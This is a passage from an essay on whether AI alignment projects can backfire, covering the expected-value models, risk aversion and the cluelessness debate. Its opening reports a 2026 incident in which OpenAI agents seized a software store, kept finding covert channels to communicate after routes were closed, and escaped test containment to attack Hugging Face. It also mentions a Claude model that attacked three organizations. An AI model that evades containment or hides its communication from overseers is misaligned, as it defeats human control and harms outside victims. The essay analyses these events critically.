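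A week later, the agents' activity crashed the software store. OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken control of it. The company fixed the flaw they had used and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way to communicate. The leaders handling the incident had not understood the importance of the earlier messages, so they had closed one route without dealing with the behavior.

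OpenAI had several chances to learn from small failures but did not learn enough to prevent a larger one. This is strong evidence against tolerating failures in the hope that people will respond. A supporter of the thermostat argument could reply that hardly anyone outside the company knew about the early failures, so the company faced no public pressure over them. But that supports disclosing failures more than it supports allowing them.

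### How people responded

The attack did increase attention to safety. In August, OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. The company paused some training, built more isolated test environments and made monitoring compulsory for many tests and training runs. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible.

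Some of this might have happened anyway, since OpenAI cites the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model as a separate reason for strengthening its safeguards. The clearest sign of a change was OpenAI's pause in September after another model had reached the internet, whereas in June it had not stopped a single test. The September incident also shows that containment was still failing after the new measures began.

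California sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Bonta calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

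According to Xinhua, the complaint also says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public saw at most about a third of the failures, and any corrective response that depends on public concern was based on misleading information. The suit could push companies to disclose more, or lead them to conclude that admitting failures is expensive. METR recognized a similar risk that its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers in future.

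The European Union is also investigating. Its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic is involved because a Claude model also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. The attack may therefore have exposed a gap in the law that regulators have no power to close.

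Not everyone drew the same lesson from the attack. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, saw OpenAI's first announcement as mainly public relations. Pennsylvania's Attorney General Sunday joined other states in demanding answers, but described the main model as one that OpenAI had released. The model was internal and OpenAI never intended to release it, so a law covering only released models would not have prevented the attack. In July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the incident implied.

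### What would settle the net effect

To judge whether the incident reduced risk overall, we would first need to know how much of the new safety effort it caused. Companies could publish their earlier plans, as in the candor training example, so that outsiders could see what changed. OpenAI's rivals would make an imperfect control group, because they read the same news and some had incidents of their own.

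We would also need to know whether the effort fixes the underlying faults. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behavior and whether a developer's remedies address the cause. Outside evaluators could then count all serious incidents, including those that companies don't disclose. A drop in both the full count and the disclosed count would suggest that the faults are being fixed, whereas a drop in only the disclosed count would probably mean that companies are hiding more incidents.

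The effort also has to last. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning but thinks it might be the last one we get. If it is, waiting for more warnings could fail even if people respond well to each one they get.

The contrast between June and September suggests that the attack made OpenAI quicker to act on smaller failures, but it doesn't show that an attack was necessary. If OpenAI had published what its agents did in May and June, public pressure might have made it stop the tests before they reached Hugging Face.

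## Putting a number on the chance of backfire

Donors must choose which alignment projects to support long before this kind of evidence arrives, if it ever does. Some use models that combine guesses about how likely a project is to help, do nothing or do harm.

### How Rethink Priorities models backfire

In 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities released a model that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of existential catastrophe. It is a Monte Carlo simulation, which means that a computer repeats the calculation many times with new random values. For a project meant to prevent extinction, each repetition, or draw, works roughly like this:

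1. The computer draws a value for each uncertain quantity, such as the yearly risk of extinction.
2. It draws whether the project does nothing, lowers the risk or raises it.
3. It compares what happens with and without the project, and records the years of human life gained or lost.

In most draws the project makes no difference, because humanity survives either way or a catastrophe happens either way. In a few draws the project prevents extinction, and in a few it causes it. The modelers could instead have reduced the benefit by a fixed percentage to allow for failure and harm. That might have given the same average, but it would not have shown how often the project does harm.

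The model came with placeholder values for an AI misalignment project costing at least $8 billion. Under these values, the project has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, it has a 70% chance of lowering the risk and a 30% chance of raising it, and the harm would be 30% as large as the benefit.

| Outcome | Chance | Effect (benefit = 1) | Chance × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
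| No effect | 97.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Lowers the risk | 2.7% × 70% = 1.89% | +1 | +0.0189 |
| Raises the risk | 2.7% × 30% = 0.81% | −0.3 | −0.0024 |
| Total | 100% | | +0.0165 |

With these values, the project's net value is positive, and it stays positive as long as the harm is less than about 2.3 times the benefit (1.89/0.81).

The values match the public discussion of the model, in which a commenter complained that $8 billion bought only a 3% chance of success. That figure seems to be the 2.7% chance of any effect, rounded up, so the chance of success is lower. More than 99.6% of the simulated results show no effect, because a change in risk counts only if it determines whether a catastrophe happens.

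The placeholder values are assumptions. The team could not agree on good values, and one modeler told readers to put "very little trust in the default parameters". According to another reply, the chance of success is low because alignment may be too hard to solve with money, or easy enough that someone would solve it anyway, and because companies may not adopt a solution that works.

The same reply conceded that a few billion dollars would probably "shake things up", so perhaps the project is more likely to have an effect, but the effect is less likely to be good. Suppose these chances are 10% and 55%. The project then has a 5.5% chance of helping and a 4.5% chance of doing harm. Its expected benefit is 2.5 times as large as before, but its chance of doing harm is more than five times as high.

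### The break-even chance of backfire

Let q be the chance that a project backfires if it has any effect, and let h be the size of the harm divided by the size of the benefit. The expected effect is then proportional to (1 − q) − q × h. This is zero when:

q = 1/(1 + h)

If q is higher than this, the project does more harm than good on average.

| Harm divided by benefit (h) | Break-even chance of backfire |
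|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 9% |

The chance of having no effect doesn't appear in the formula. It affects whether a project is worth its cost, but not whether the project raises or lowers expected risk.

People often argue about q and pay less attention to h, which can matter more. A donor might think a project is 70% likely to help if it has any effect. Those odds are good enough if the harm would be no larger than the benefit, but not if the harm would be three times as large. The placeholder value of 0.3 is optimistic for a project that could start a race between companies, since the race might add far more risk than the project was likely to remove.

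Someone unsure about h should use its average. If h is equally likely to be 0.3 or 10, the average is 5.15 and the break-even chance is about 16%. Averaging the two break-even chances in the table would give 43%, which is much too high.

### Why the model's results can change sign

By default, the model makes 150,000 draws and covers only the next thousand years. When users include a longer future, the average result swings between positive and negative from one run to the next. Rethink Priorities reports that the average stabilizes only after billions of draws.

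The placeholder values help explain this. If the project has no effect in more than 99.6% of draws, it has one in fewer than 600 of the 150,000. Because the harm is smaller as well as less likely, the project would cause a catastrophe in only about 11% of those (0.0024 out of 0.0213). Suppose one draw has a future so large that it outweighs all the others combined. The run's average then has the same sign as that draw, so about one such run in nine would make the project look harmful, even though its true average effect is positive.

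More draws can fix that problem, but not a wrong assumption. The model draws each input independently, so the chance of backfire is the same whether the future is small or enormous. The modelers warn that if projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would spread quickly through space, the expected value could be "massively negative".

For example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the future is 10,000 times as valuable as it otherwise would be. If h is 0.3 and the chance of backfire is 30% whether the future is large or small, the project is clearly good. But suppose the chance of backfire is 80% with the large future and 29.5% with the small one. The average is still 30%, but the project now does harm in expectation, because the chance of backfire with the large future, which matters most, is above the break-even chance of 77%. The modelers haven't ruled out a link between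 the value of the future and the chance of backfire, but they don't claim that one exists.

The model also omits backfires in which people survive but the future is about as bad as extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship. It covers extinction and smaller catastrophes, but Schmied's list of possible results of safety work also includes a takeover by people. The model further assumes that a project changes the risk for only a few decades.

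### How risk aversion changes the verdict

The calculations so far are risk-neutral, meaning that only the average matters. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes three reasons to depart from this:

- **Avoiding the worst** gives extra weight to the worst states of the world, such as human extinction.
- **Difference-making** gives extra weight to the possibility that one's own money achieves nothing or does harm.
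- **Ambiguity aversion** makes people cautious when they don't know the probabilities.

People who want to avoid the worst outcome are usually keener than others to fund work against extinction. But such work could backfire and make that outcome more likely. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) therefore advises them to consider backfire even more carefully than a risk-neutral donor would.

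Difference-making has a stronger effect. One simple rule starts with the worst result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. With the placeholder values, the worst result is −0.3. There is a 99.19% chance of avoiding it, which improves the result by 0.3, and a 1.89% chance of improving it by a further 1.

- **Risk-neutral:** −0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9919 + 1 × 0.0189 = +0.0165
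- **Risk-averse:** −0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9919² + 1 × 0.0189² = −0.0045

Squaring reduces the chance of helping from 1.89% to less than 0.04%, and the chance of avoiding harm from 99.2% to 98.4%. The weight on the benefit almost disappears, while the weight on the harm doubles. Projects that rarely have any effect are therefore especially sensitive to this kind of risk aversion.

Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities used more elaborate rules to assess twelve hypothetical projects, each costing $100 million. The projects differed in how likely they were to have an effect, how likely that effect was to be good and how much risk they removed if they succeeded. Duffy counted only benefits over the next 120 to 180 years. The table shows four of the projects, with the risk-neutral result in years of healthy life gained per $1,000.

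| Scenario | Chance of an effect | Chance it is good | Risk-neutral result | Slight difference-making aversion | Stronger ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 13 | Negative | Negative |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 88 | Negative | Positive |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 188 | Positive | Positive |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 806 | Negative | Negative |

Scenario 9 had more than four times the expected benefit of scenario 4, but of the two, only scenario 4 stayed positive throughout. All seven projects with a 45% chance of doing harm became negative under slight difference-making aversion. Of the five with a 10% chance, only scenario 7 became negative, and only under one of the two rules that Duffy tried. When Duffy applied a moderate aversion to the worst outcomes alone, all twelve projects stayed positive.

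Duffy acknowledges that some assumptions favor this kind of work, namely that every project is good in expectation and that the harm is never larger than the benefit. The results show how attitudes to risk change how such projects are judged, but Duffy chose the 10% and 45% chances as inputs, so they are not evidence of how often real projects backfire.

The risk aversion needed is modest. A risk-neutral person would choose any chance above 1% of saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain. In Duffy's earlier report on risk aversion, someone who insists on a chance of at least 3% would fund none of the existential risk projects under one of the difference-making rules.

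### A fund that changes sign

In 2026 Rethink Priorities replaced the model with Donor Compass, which compares charitable funds. *How the Donor Compass model works* gives the example of a donor who cares only about people, including those in the distant future. For this donor, an AI safety fund scores 1.10 × 10³⁰ if they are risk-neutral and −2.71 × 10³¹ if they are skeptical of the most optimistic results. GiveWell, which funds global health programs, scores about 20,000 in both cases.

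The skeptical setting gives full weight to results up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, the weight falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th. According to the walkthrough, the most likely outcome is then treated as slightly harmful. But the expected value of a project that most likely has no effect could also turn from positive to negative, because the setting discounts rare benefits and not rare harms.

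With the 2023 placeholders, all of the benefit is in the top 1.89% of results. The skeptical setting would count that 1.89% as only about 0.05%, but would count the 0.81% of results that are harmful in full. The expected effect would fall from +0.0165 to about −0.002. A donor might have good reasons to distrust very optimistic results, but someone who distrusts extreme results in general should discount the extreme harms too.

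In this example, the AI fund's negative score is about 25 times as large as its positive one. A donor who takes a weighted average of the two will therefore get a negative result unless they give the risk-neutral view more than 96% of the weight.

### How funders handle the risk of harm

Rethink Priorities now uses the newer model to give away money through a fund that opened in May 2026. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* reports a first round of more than $700,000. According to the Rethink Priorities announcement, the model has eight risk profiles, ranging from risk-neutral to one that gives significant extra weight to avoiding harm.

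Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* assumes that each fund becomes less effective as it receives more money, but acknowledges that its model doesn't distinguish between a falling chance of success and a rising chance of harm. Suppose the average effect of a grant falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The chance of success may have dropped from 60% to 30%, or it may still be 60% with a new 30% chance of an equally large harm. A risk-averse donor should care which it is. *Methodology* also notes that one bad action can damage related projects, and that this may be most important for AI, where many groups try to influence policy in the same countries.

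Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* describes a way to proceed without a number. The funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, was unsure whether some changes would lower catastrophic risk by improving political conditions or raise it by leaving less time to prepare. It therefore concentrated on academic research, new institutions and training people, and supported grantees who disagreed with one another. This reduces its reliance on any one theory, but the work could still backfire, since people trained for safety work may go on to speed up capabilities.

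Few other published estimates exist. Clatterbuck says that researchers surveyed about existential risk typically expect an effective project to remove between 0.001 and 0.1 percentage points of risk per $1 billion. That is an estimate of the benefit if a project works, not of the chance that it backfires. No survey of experts seems to cover how likely a typical alignment project is to raise total risk. Karnofsky doubts that the odds of doing good are much better than even. This is one of the few overall judgments, but it is a remark about a whole field, not a calculation.

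Clatterbuck also offers an openly speculative ranking of work on AI by how well it suits risk-averse people. Governance and evaluations look fairly safe, a pause in AI development looks riskier because less scrupulous developers might get ahead, and building new abilities for AI agents looks worst. Work that depends on how people will react, including much of governance, is generally harder to predict.

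### An estimate for one project

Someone assessing a particular project therefore has to build an estimate from parts. Suppose a nonprofit is developing a training method that makes AI agents ask a person before they do anything irreversible, such as sending money. The figures below are invented, except for the base rates, and risk is measured in arbitrary points.

The first quantity is the chance that the method makes agents behave worse, and the estimate starts from a base rate. Among crime prevention programs, about 3% had a detected harmful effect, and a rough allowance for missed harms raised this to 19%. The team chooses 10%. It also guesses a 50% chance that the method fixes the fault, which would remove 4 points of risk, a 20% chance that it only hides the fault from tests, and a remaining 20% chance that it changes nothing.

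**Two other mechanisms add to the estimate.** If test results improve, whether or not the fault is gone, there is a 30% chance that a company releases its agents sooner, which adds 3 points. If the method really works, there is also a 20% chance that the more useful agents attract investment and speed up AI progress, which adds 2 points.

| What the method does | Chance | Direct change in risk | Chance of a net rise in risk | Contribution to backfire |
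|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the fault | 50% | −4 | 6% | 3% |
| Only hides the fault | 20% | 0 | 30% | 6% |
| Changes nothing | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Makes agents worse | 10% | +2 | 100% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | | | 19% |

If the method works, neither an earlier release alone (−4 + 3 = −1) nor faster progress alone would cancel the benefit. Risk rises only if both happen, and the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% if they are independent.

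The chance of backfire is 19%, but on average the project lowers risk by about 1 point. The chance that it has any net effect is 66%, so the chance of backfire given an effect is 19/66, or 29%. Because the average harm is about 0.73 times the average benefit, that chance would have to rise from 29% to 58% for the project to only break even.

**The two harms may be dependent.** An earlier release and faster progress might have the same cause, such as strong demand for AI agents. If faster progress happened only alongside an earlier release, both would occur in 20% of the cases where the method works, and the total chance of backfire would rise to 26%. If the two never happened together, it would fall to 16%. The average change in risk is the same in all three cases, because average harms add up. Dependence matters more to a donor who especially wants to avoid backfire than to a risk-neutral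 one.

**Give an interval.** The team repeats the calculation with optimistic and pessimistic guesses, keeping the chance that the method works at 50%.

| | Optimistic | Central | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method makes agents worse | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Method only hides the fault | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Earlier release if tests improve | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Faster AI progress if the method works | 10% | 20% | 40% |
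| **Chance of backfire** | **5%** | **19%** | **50%** |
| **Average change in risk** | **−1.7** | **−1.0** | **+0.2** |

The chance of backfire is probably between 5% and 50%, and a single figure such as 19% would be too precise. All the pessimistic guesses are unlikely to be right at once, but if they were, the project would do harm on average.

**Adding up the chances of everything that could go wrong leads to double counting.** Here the total would be 61%, more than three times the central estimate, with 10% for worse behavior, 20% for hidden faults, 21% for an earlier release and 10% for faster progress. This total counts a hidden fault as a harm in itself and then counts the resulting early release again. It also counts every early release as a backfire, even when the method removes more risk than the release adds.

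Base rates can cause the same mistake. The crime prevention figures cover harm to the people in a program and include almost nothing about competitors, so the team can reasonably add the reactions of AI companies. If it had started with a base rate for the effect of safety projects on total risk, adding those reactions would have counted them twice, because that rate would already include them.

**Checking for omitted benefits.** Suppose the nonprofit also publishes its tests, and other developers use them to remove 1 point of risk whatever happens to the method. The chance of backfire falls only from 19% to 16%, but the average reduction in risk doubles to about 2 points. People looking for ways a project could go wrong can easily miss such benefits, just as enthusiasts can miss the harms.

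A trial on realistic tasks that agents don't recognize as tests would change this estimate the most. If the method worked in the trial, the estimated chance of backfire would fall from 19% to 6%. If the method hid the fault or made agents worse, the nonprofit could abandon it before any company adopted it.

After that, the team would most need to know whether companies will release their agents sooner. For a method known to work, the average reduction in risk is 3.6 points if companies keep to their original schedules, but only 1.8 points if there is a 60% chance of an earlier release. Before sharing the method with a company, the nonprofit could ask it to commit to a release schedule.

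## Whether the overall sign can be known at all

Even a careful estimate for one project covers only some of its possible effects. In the October 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, host Rob Wiblin asked how confident people can be that a well-defined AI safety project does more good than harm, suggesting 60% or 51% as possible answers. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thought the odds were "worse than 51/49" and would look closer to even as people discovered more considerations.

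Those two answers imply very different expected benefits. If a project's possible benefit and harm are equally large, a 60% chance of helping gives an expected net benefit of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the full benefit, while a 51% chance gives only 0.02 times. At 51%, a harm just 5% larger than the benefit would make the project harmful in expectation. Karnofsky still thinks AI is probably the most important problem to work on, but because the sign is so uncertain, he doesn't think it is orders of magnitude more important than other causes.

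Wiblin defended 60/40 for effects over the next 20 to 50 years and accepted that 51/49 might be more realistic over billions of years. Karnofsky agreed that a smaller scope makes 60/40 more reasonable, but said that most people enter the field hoping to improve the whole future. By that standard, he said, even giving out malaria bed nets would be close to 50/50. So part of Karnofsky's doubt is about the distant future in general, not alignment. Someone who only wants to know whether a project lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 can ignore that part.

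The odds for the whole field can also be better than the odds for one project. Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all safety work would be only 51% likely to help, and Karnofsky agreed, because random errors tend to average out. Among 10,000 independent projects of equal size, each with a 51% chance of helping, the chance that more help than harm is about 98%. But a shared mistake, such as wrongly assuming that an AI takeover would be worse than a human one, would not average out.

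### Considerations that can reverse the sign

Many measures against an AI takeover concentrate power. Helen Toner, then interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, told 80,000 Hours in November 2025 that this is appealing because a few AI developers can coordinate more easily than many and are easier for governments to regulate. But if they avoid disaster, a very small group will control an extremely powerful technology, and Toner points out that such groups have usually been bad for everyone else. She doesn't think spreading AI as widely as possible is the answer either.

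In the same conversation, Wiblin said that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, and that the right policy depends heavily on this figure. Suppose a treaty limiting advanced AI to one international project would remove a fifth of that risk but add 2 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes would be equally bad.

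| Chance of losing control without the treaty | Risk removed | Risk added | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 2 points | +1.98 points |
| 10% | 2 points | 2 points | 0 |
| 50% | 10 points | 2 points | −8 points |

The treaty backfires if the chance of losing control is below 10%. That threshold falls to 5% if a dictatorship would be half as bad as losing control, and rises to 20% if it would be twice as bad.

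People also disagree about which kind of takeover would be worse. Karnofsky suggests that people who seized power might be more likely than AI systems to inflict suffering deliberately. He can also imagine AIs with better values than ours, in which case successful alignment would keep less wise beings in charge forever. Suppose alignment work cuts the chance of an AI takeover by 4 percentage points but raises the chance of a human takeover by 2, because obedient AI is a better tool for a dictator. The total chance of a takeover falls, but the work still does harm if a human takeover would be more than twice as bad as an AI takeover. Two people with different values could therefore agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about the sign.

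If AI systems have interests, controlling them may wrong them. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* adds that preventing human extinction would then be less valuable, presumably because AIs that outlived us could have good lives too.

Advocacy can create opponents. Karnofsky says almost everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, whereas in AI, some coalition usually wants the exact opposite of whatever a campaigner proposes. He has heard many stories of people who did great safety work but annoyed someone. Technical researchers can't avoid politics either, because their results influence which policies look workable. Karnofsky thinks most work that affects policy shifts power toward or away from the center, so its chance of doing harm approaches 50%.

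These figures are impressions, and someone could accept the same possible harms and still put the odds at 70/30. Schmied gives a roughly 60% chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far, but with very low confidence.

### Ignorance that cancels out and ignorance that doesn't

Philosophers call it cluelessness when someone can't tell which of two actions would have better consequences. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes a simple kind from a complex kind. In an example of the simple kind, someone stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes other people's journeys and eventually affects which children they conceive. The actions of those children and their descendants will matter far more than one safe crossing.

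The later effects don't fade, and they are unlikely to cancel out in reality. If each of 10,000 effects is independently and equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will be about 80 units from zero on average. But nobody has any reason to expect the unforeseen effects to favor helping over walking past, so they cancel out in expectation, and the safe crossing is enough reason to help.

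This reasoning treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no evidence to separate them, and critics object that the answer can depend on how you divide them up. If you know nothing about the color of a book, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives a 50% chance of red, while dividing them into ten colors gives 10%. Greaves thinks the reasoning is still sound in cases like the road crossing.

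Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. There are specific reasons to expect the treaty to prevent accidents, and different reasons to expect it to help a dictator. Nothing suggests they are equally strong, so assuming they cancel out would be a guess. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If so, cluelessness is a more serious problem for ordinary decisions than it seemed, but no less serious for AI safety.

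### DiGiovanni's argument

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a summary of a longer series of posts, argues that nobody is justified in preferring any action to another on the basis of its total consequences for everyone. The argument has three premises:

1. **What a justified preference requires.** We need reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the possible consequences, would rate one action higher. A rule of thumb isn't enough by itself.
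2. **When we lack such a reason.** If our picture of the consequences is too coarse, any number we put on them is arbitrary, and so is a "best guess" about which action is better.
3. **Our actual situation.** Our picture is that coarse for any two actions. We can't describe outcomes such as an AI takeover in enough detail to value them precisely, and nobody has thought of some of the effects that matter.

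The claim about our actual situation rests partly on history. DiGiovanni argues that people trying to do good on the largest scale have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions, so they have probably missed others. DiGiovanni also argues that we can't assume undiscovered effects cancel out in expectation the way they do in the road crossing, because we have some evidence about them, such as the biases that affect which ideas occur to people. This evidence points in several directions, and we don't know how to weigh it.

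DiGiovanni concludes that the expected value of safety work has no determinate sign, so we can't call it good, bad or neutral in expectation. This is different from concluding that safety work is probably harmful. The argument also doesn't affect other reasons for acting, such as honesty or compassion.

Imprecise probabilities are one way to represent this. They replace a single probability with a range that the evidence allows. In the table, each project's benefit and harm would be equally large, so if the chance of helping is p, the expected effect is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

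| Project | Chance of helping | Expected effect | Better than doing nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% to 70% | −0.2 to +0.4 | No verdict |
| B | 55% to 80% | +0.1 to +0.6 | Yes |

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni counts one option as better only if it does better at every point in the range. Project B passes this test and project A doesn't. DiGiovanni believes that every project fails it, as A does, once we count all the distant effects. The middle of A's range, 55%, gives +0.1, but 45% gives −0.1 and is just as reasonable a choice if the evidence doesn't favor 55% over it.

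Some comparisons are still possible when the range includes zero. If A's team also publishes tests that are worth 0.1 whatever else happens, the expected effect becomes −0.1 to +0.5. We still can't say whether the team's work is better than doing nothing, but publishing the tests is better than not publishing them at every point in the range. DiGiovanni would deny that anyone can know the tests are worth 0.1 once all their distant effects are included.

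### Replies to the argument

In August 2026, the EA Forum held a contest for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument and received 76 essays. According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), the essays did not significantly change the judges' minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so this is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

**People still need a best guess.** Refusing to compare the options doesn't remove the need to choose. DiGiovanni quotes Soares, who imagines someone forced at gunpoint to name an exact minute. They can't justify that much precision, but they should still choose as well as they can. Lewis, another critic, adds that people's guesses about hard geopolitical questions have beaten chance. If guesses about which projects help are also even slightly better than chance, they are enough to favor one project over another.

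DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give us a reason for the choice, and that success in forecasting geopolitical questions may not carry over to total consequences, which nobody can check. Lewis's evidence is more relevant to whether a project will lower the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next few decades, because that is closer to the questions forecasters have answered. But even according to the reply, the guess may be barely better than a coin toss, which is roughly what Karnofsky believes.

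*A case for ignoring unawareness* considers a bolder version, which is to act as if DiGiovanni were wrong. The reasoning is that if he is right, no action has better expected consequences than another, so nobody loses anything by ignoring him. But a donor might have to break a promise to fund a safety project. DiGiovanni's argument might remove the reason to fund the project, but it wouldn't remove the reason to keep the promise.

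If nobody can tell whether a project is better or worse than doing nothing, the case for doing nothing is as uncertain as the case for the project. DiGiovanni accepts this, since DiGiovanni's argument applies to every pair of actions. This uncertainty gives a safety researcher no reason either to resign or to stay.

**The argument would paralyze every choice.** In a comment on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, Halstead objects that similar reasoning seems to apply to decisions about one's own interests, yet Halstead still would not walk into a road without looking. DiGiovanni answers that the two cases differ in degree, because pedestrians understand how cars work and have long experience of crossing roads, while nobody has comparable experience of shaping the far future.

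Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, argues that people can justifiably compare options in at least some contrived cases, such as whether to press a button that would cause a catastrophe. If so, DiGiovanni's claim about every pair of actions is too strong. But Buhler leaves open whether a real alignment project is more like the button or more like a case where nobody can tell which option is better.

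Others think that people could extend what can be known by working harder. West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, argues that people miss considerations because they spend too little time thinking, and proposes that they deliberate until the chance of having missed something important is low. This works only if they can estimate that chance, and the considerations they have found so far may be a poor guide to those they have missed. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that a question can be hard without being hopeless, and that it is premature to say nobody could reach a reasonable judgment however carefully they investigated. DiGiovanni allows that far more evidence and better theories might end our cluelessness about some choices, but expects both to be very hard to get.

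**Some actions look good under a wider range of assumptions than others.** Toner recommends making AI companies disclose more, building up technical expertise in government, and strengthening defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Wiblin adds tools for detecting hidden goals in AI systems. These could expose both goals a model picked up by accident and secret loyalties someone planted to seize power. Unlike the treaty, such tools could help whether the chance of losing control is 0.1% or 50%.

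Under this reply, robustness still covers only the considerations people have thought of. Protecting AI systems from sabotage, for example, also seems to help against both dangers, but it could make a race to superintelligence more likely. Wiblin described a proposal in which the United States and China avoid such a race partly because each fears that the other has sabotaged its systems. Better protection would remove that fear. Karnofsky answered that frightened leaders might race anyway. Neither knows whether the fear would prevent a race, so protection against sabotage may not be robust after all.

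The contest's winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that imprecise probabilities can still rule out some options. Suppose that on one view of AI, working for a responsible AI company is worth +10 and campaigning for a pause is worth −10, and on another view the values are reversed. A third option is worth −2 on both views. Neither the job nor the campaign beats it on both views, but tossing a coin between them does, because the coin toss is worth 0 on average on either view, so choosing the third option is a mistake. One judge found the argument neat but wasn't persuaded, because the remaining options can still look terrible on some views, as the job and the campaign each do here.

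Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects that DiGiovanni's test is too abrupt, because a single outlying assumption can turn a clear verdict into none. Vinding proposes degrees of preference instead. One formula compares an option with doing nothing by dividing the middle of its range by half the range's width. Project A scores 0.1/0.3 = 0.33, and project B scores 0.35/0.25 = 1.4. Any score above 1 would pass DiGiovanni's test, so only B would pass, but Vinding's formula still gives A weak support. A judge quoted in *Results* doubted that anyone could place the ends of such ranges well enough to use the scores.

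The other second-place essay recommends judging an action by its effects on each person, ignoring people when we can't tell whether it makes them better or worse off. This might favor safety work that protects today's users from a faulty product. But this approach leaves the sign of the total effect unknown, and the judges doubted that it would give clear advice in practice, since most actions will also benefit some people in the far future and harm others.

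### Acting when the sign is unclear

People who can't tell whether an action helps often try to keep their options open. Karnofsky doubts that this works in policy, because nobody knows who will be in power later or what they will want. Suppose a law lets the government take control of AI development in an emergency. Using this power well would lower the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, and using it badly would raise the risk by 5. The law then lowers expected risk only if the chance of good use is above 62.5%. *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* raises a similar problem for donors who save their money until they know more. Whoever controls the money later may choose badly and will have more of it to do harm with.

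Reversible steps limit the damage from a mistake if someone notices it in time. But some steps only look reversible. If a company stops using a training method, its rivals will still know how the method works. A country that ends a pause in AI development can't easily take back the lead that less careful developers gained during it.

Another precaution is to avoid acting alone. Suppose ten groups know of a research result that would be dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it is safe. If any group can publish alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If publication needs the support of six groups, the chance falls below 0.02%. But requiring all ten to agree would often block good projects. If each group has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, the chance that at least one vetoes it is also about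 65%.

Majority decisions avoid both problems only if the groups make their mistakes independently. If all ten groups have learned the same mistaken theory, a vote among them won't correct it. Toner thinks that many people who take extreme AI risks seriously come from the same social and intellectual circle, and that this contributes to groupthink.

Several writers support gathering information first. Vinding recommends research to refine the estimates, and Toner wants more basic research into how AI systems work, so that people can respond better in one or five years. But others continue to build more powerful systems while the research goes on, and its results can influence policy for better or worse. DiGiovanni doubts that leaving the hard decisions to better-informed successors avoids the problem. Schmied, in a comment on DiGiovanni's post, is skeptical that the downsides of promoting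 wisdom and cooperation could outweigh the benefits they intuitively seem to have.

Information is most useful when it could change a decision. In the treaty example, someone who puts the chance of losing control at 9% should oppose the treaty, but a study that raised their estimate to 12% would give them reason to support it. The same study would be much less useful to someone who puts the chance at 0.1% or 50%, because it would be unlikely to move them across the 10% threshold.
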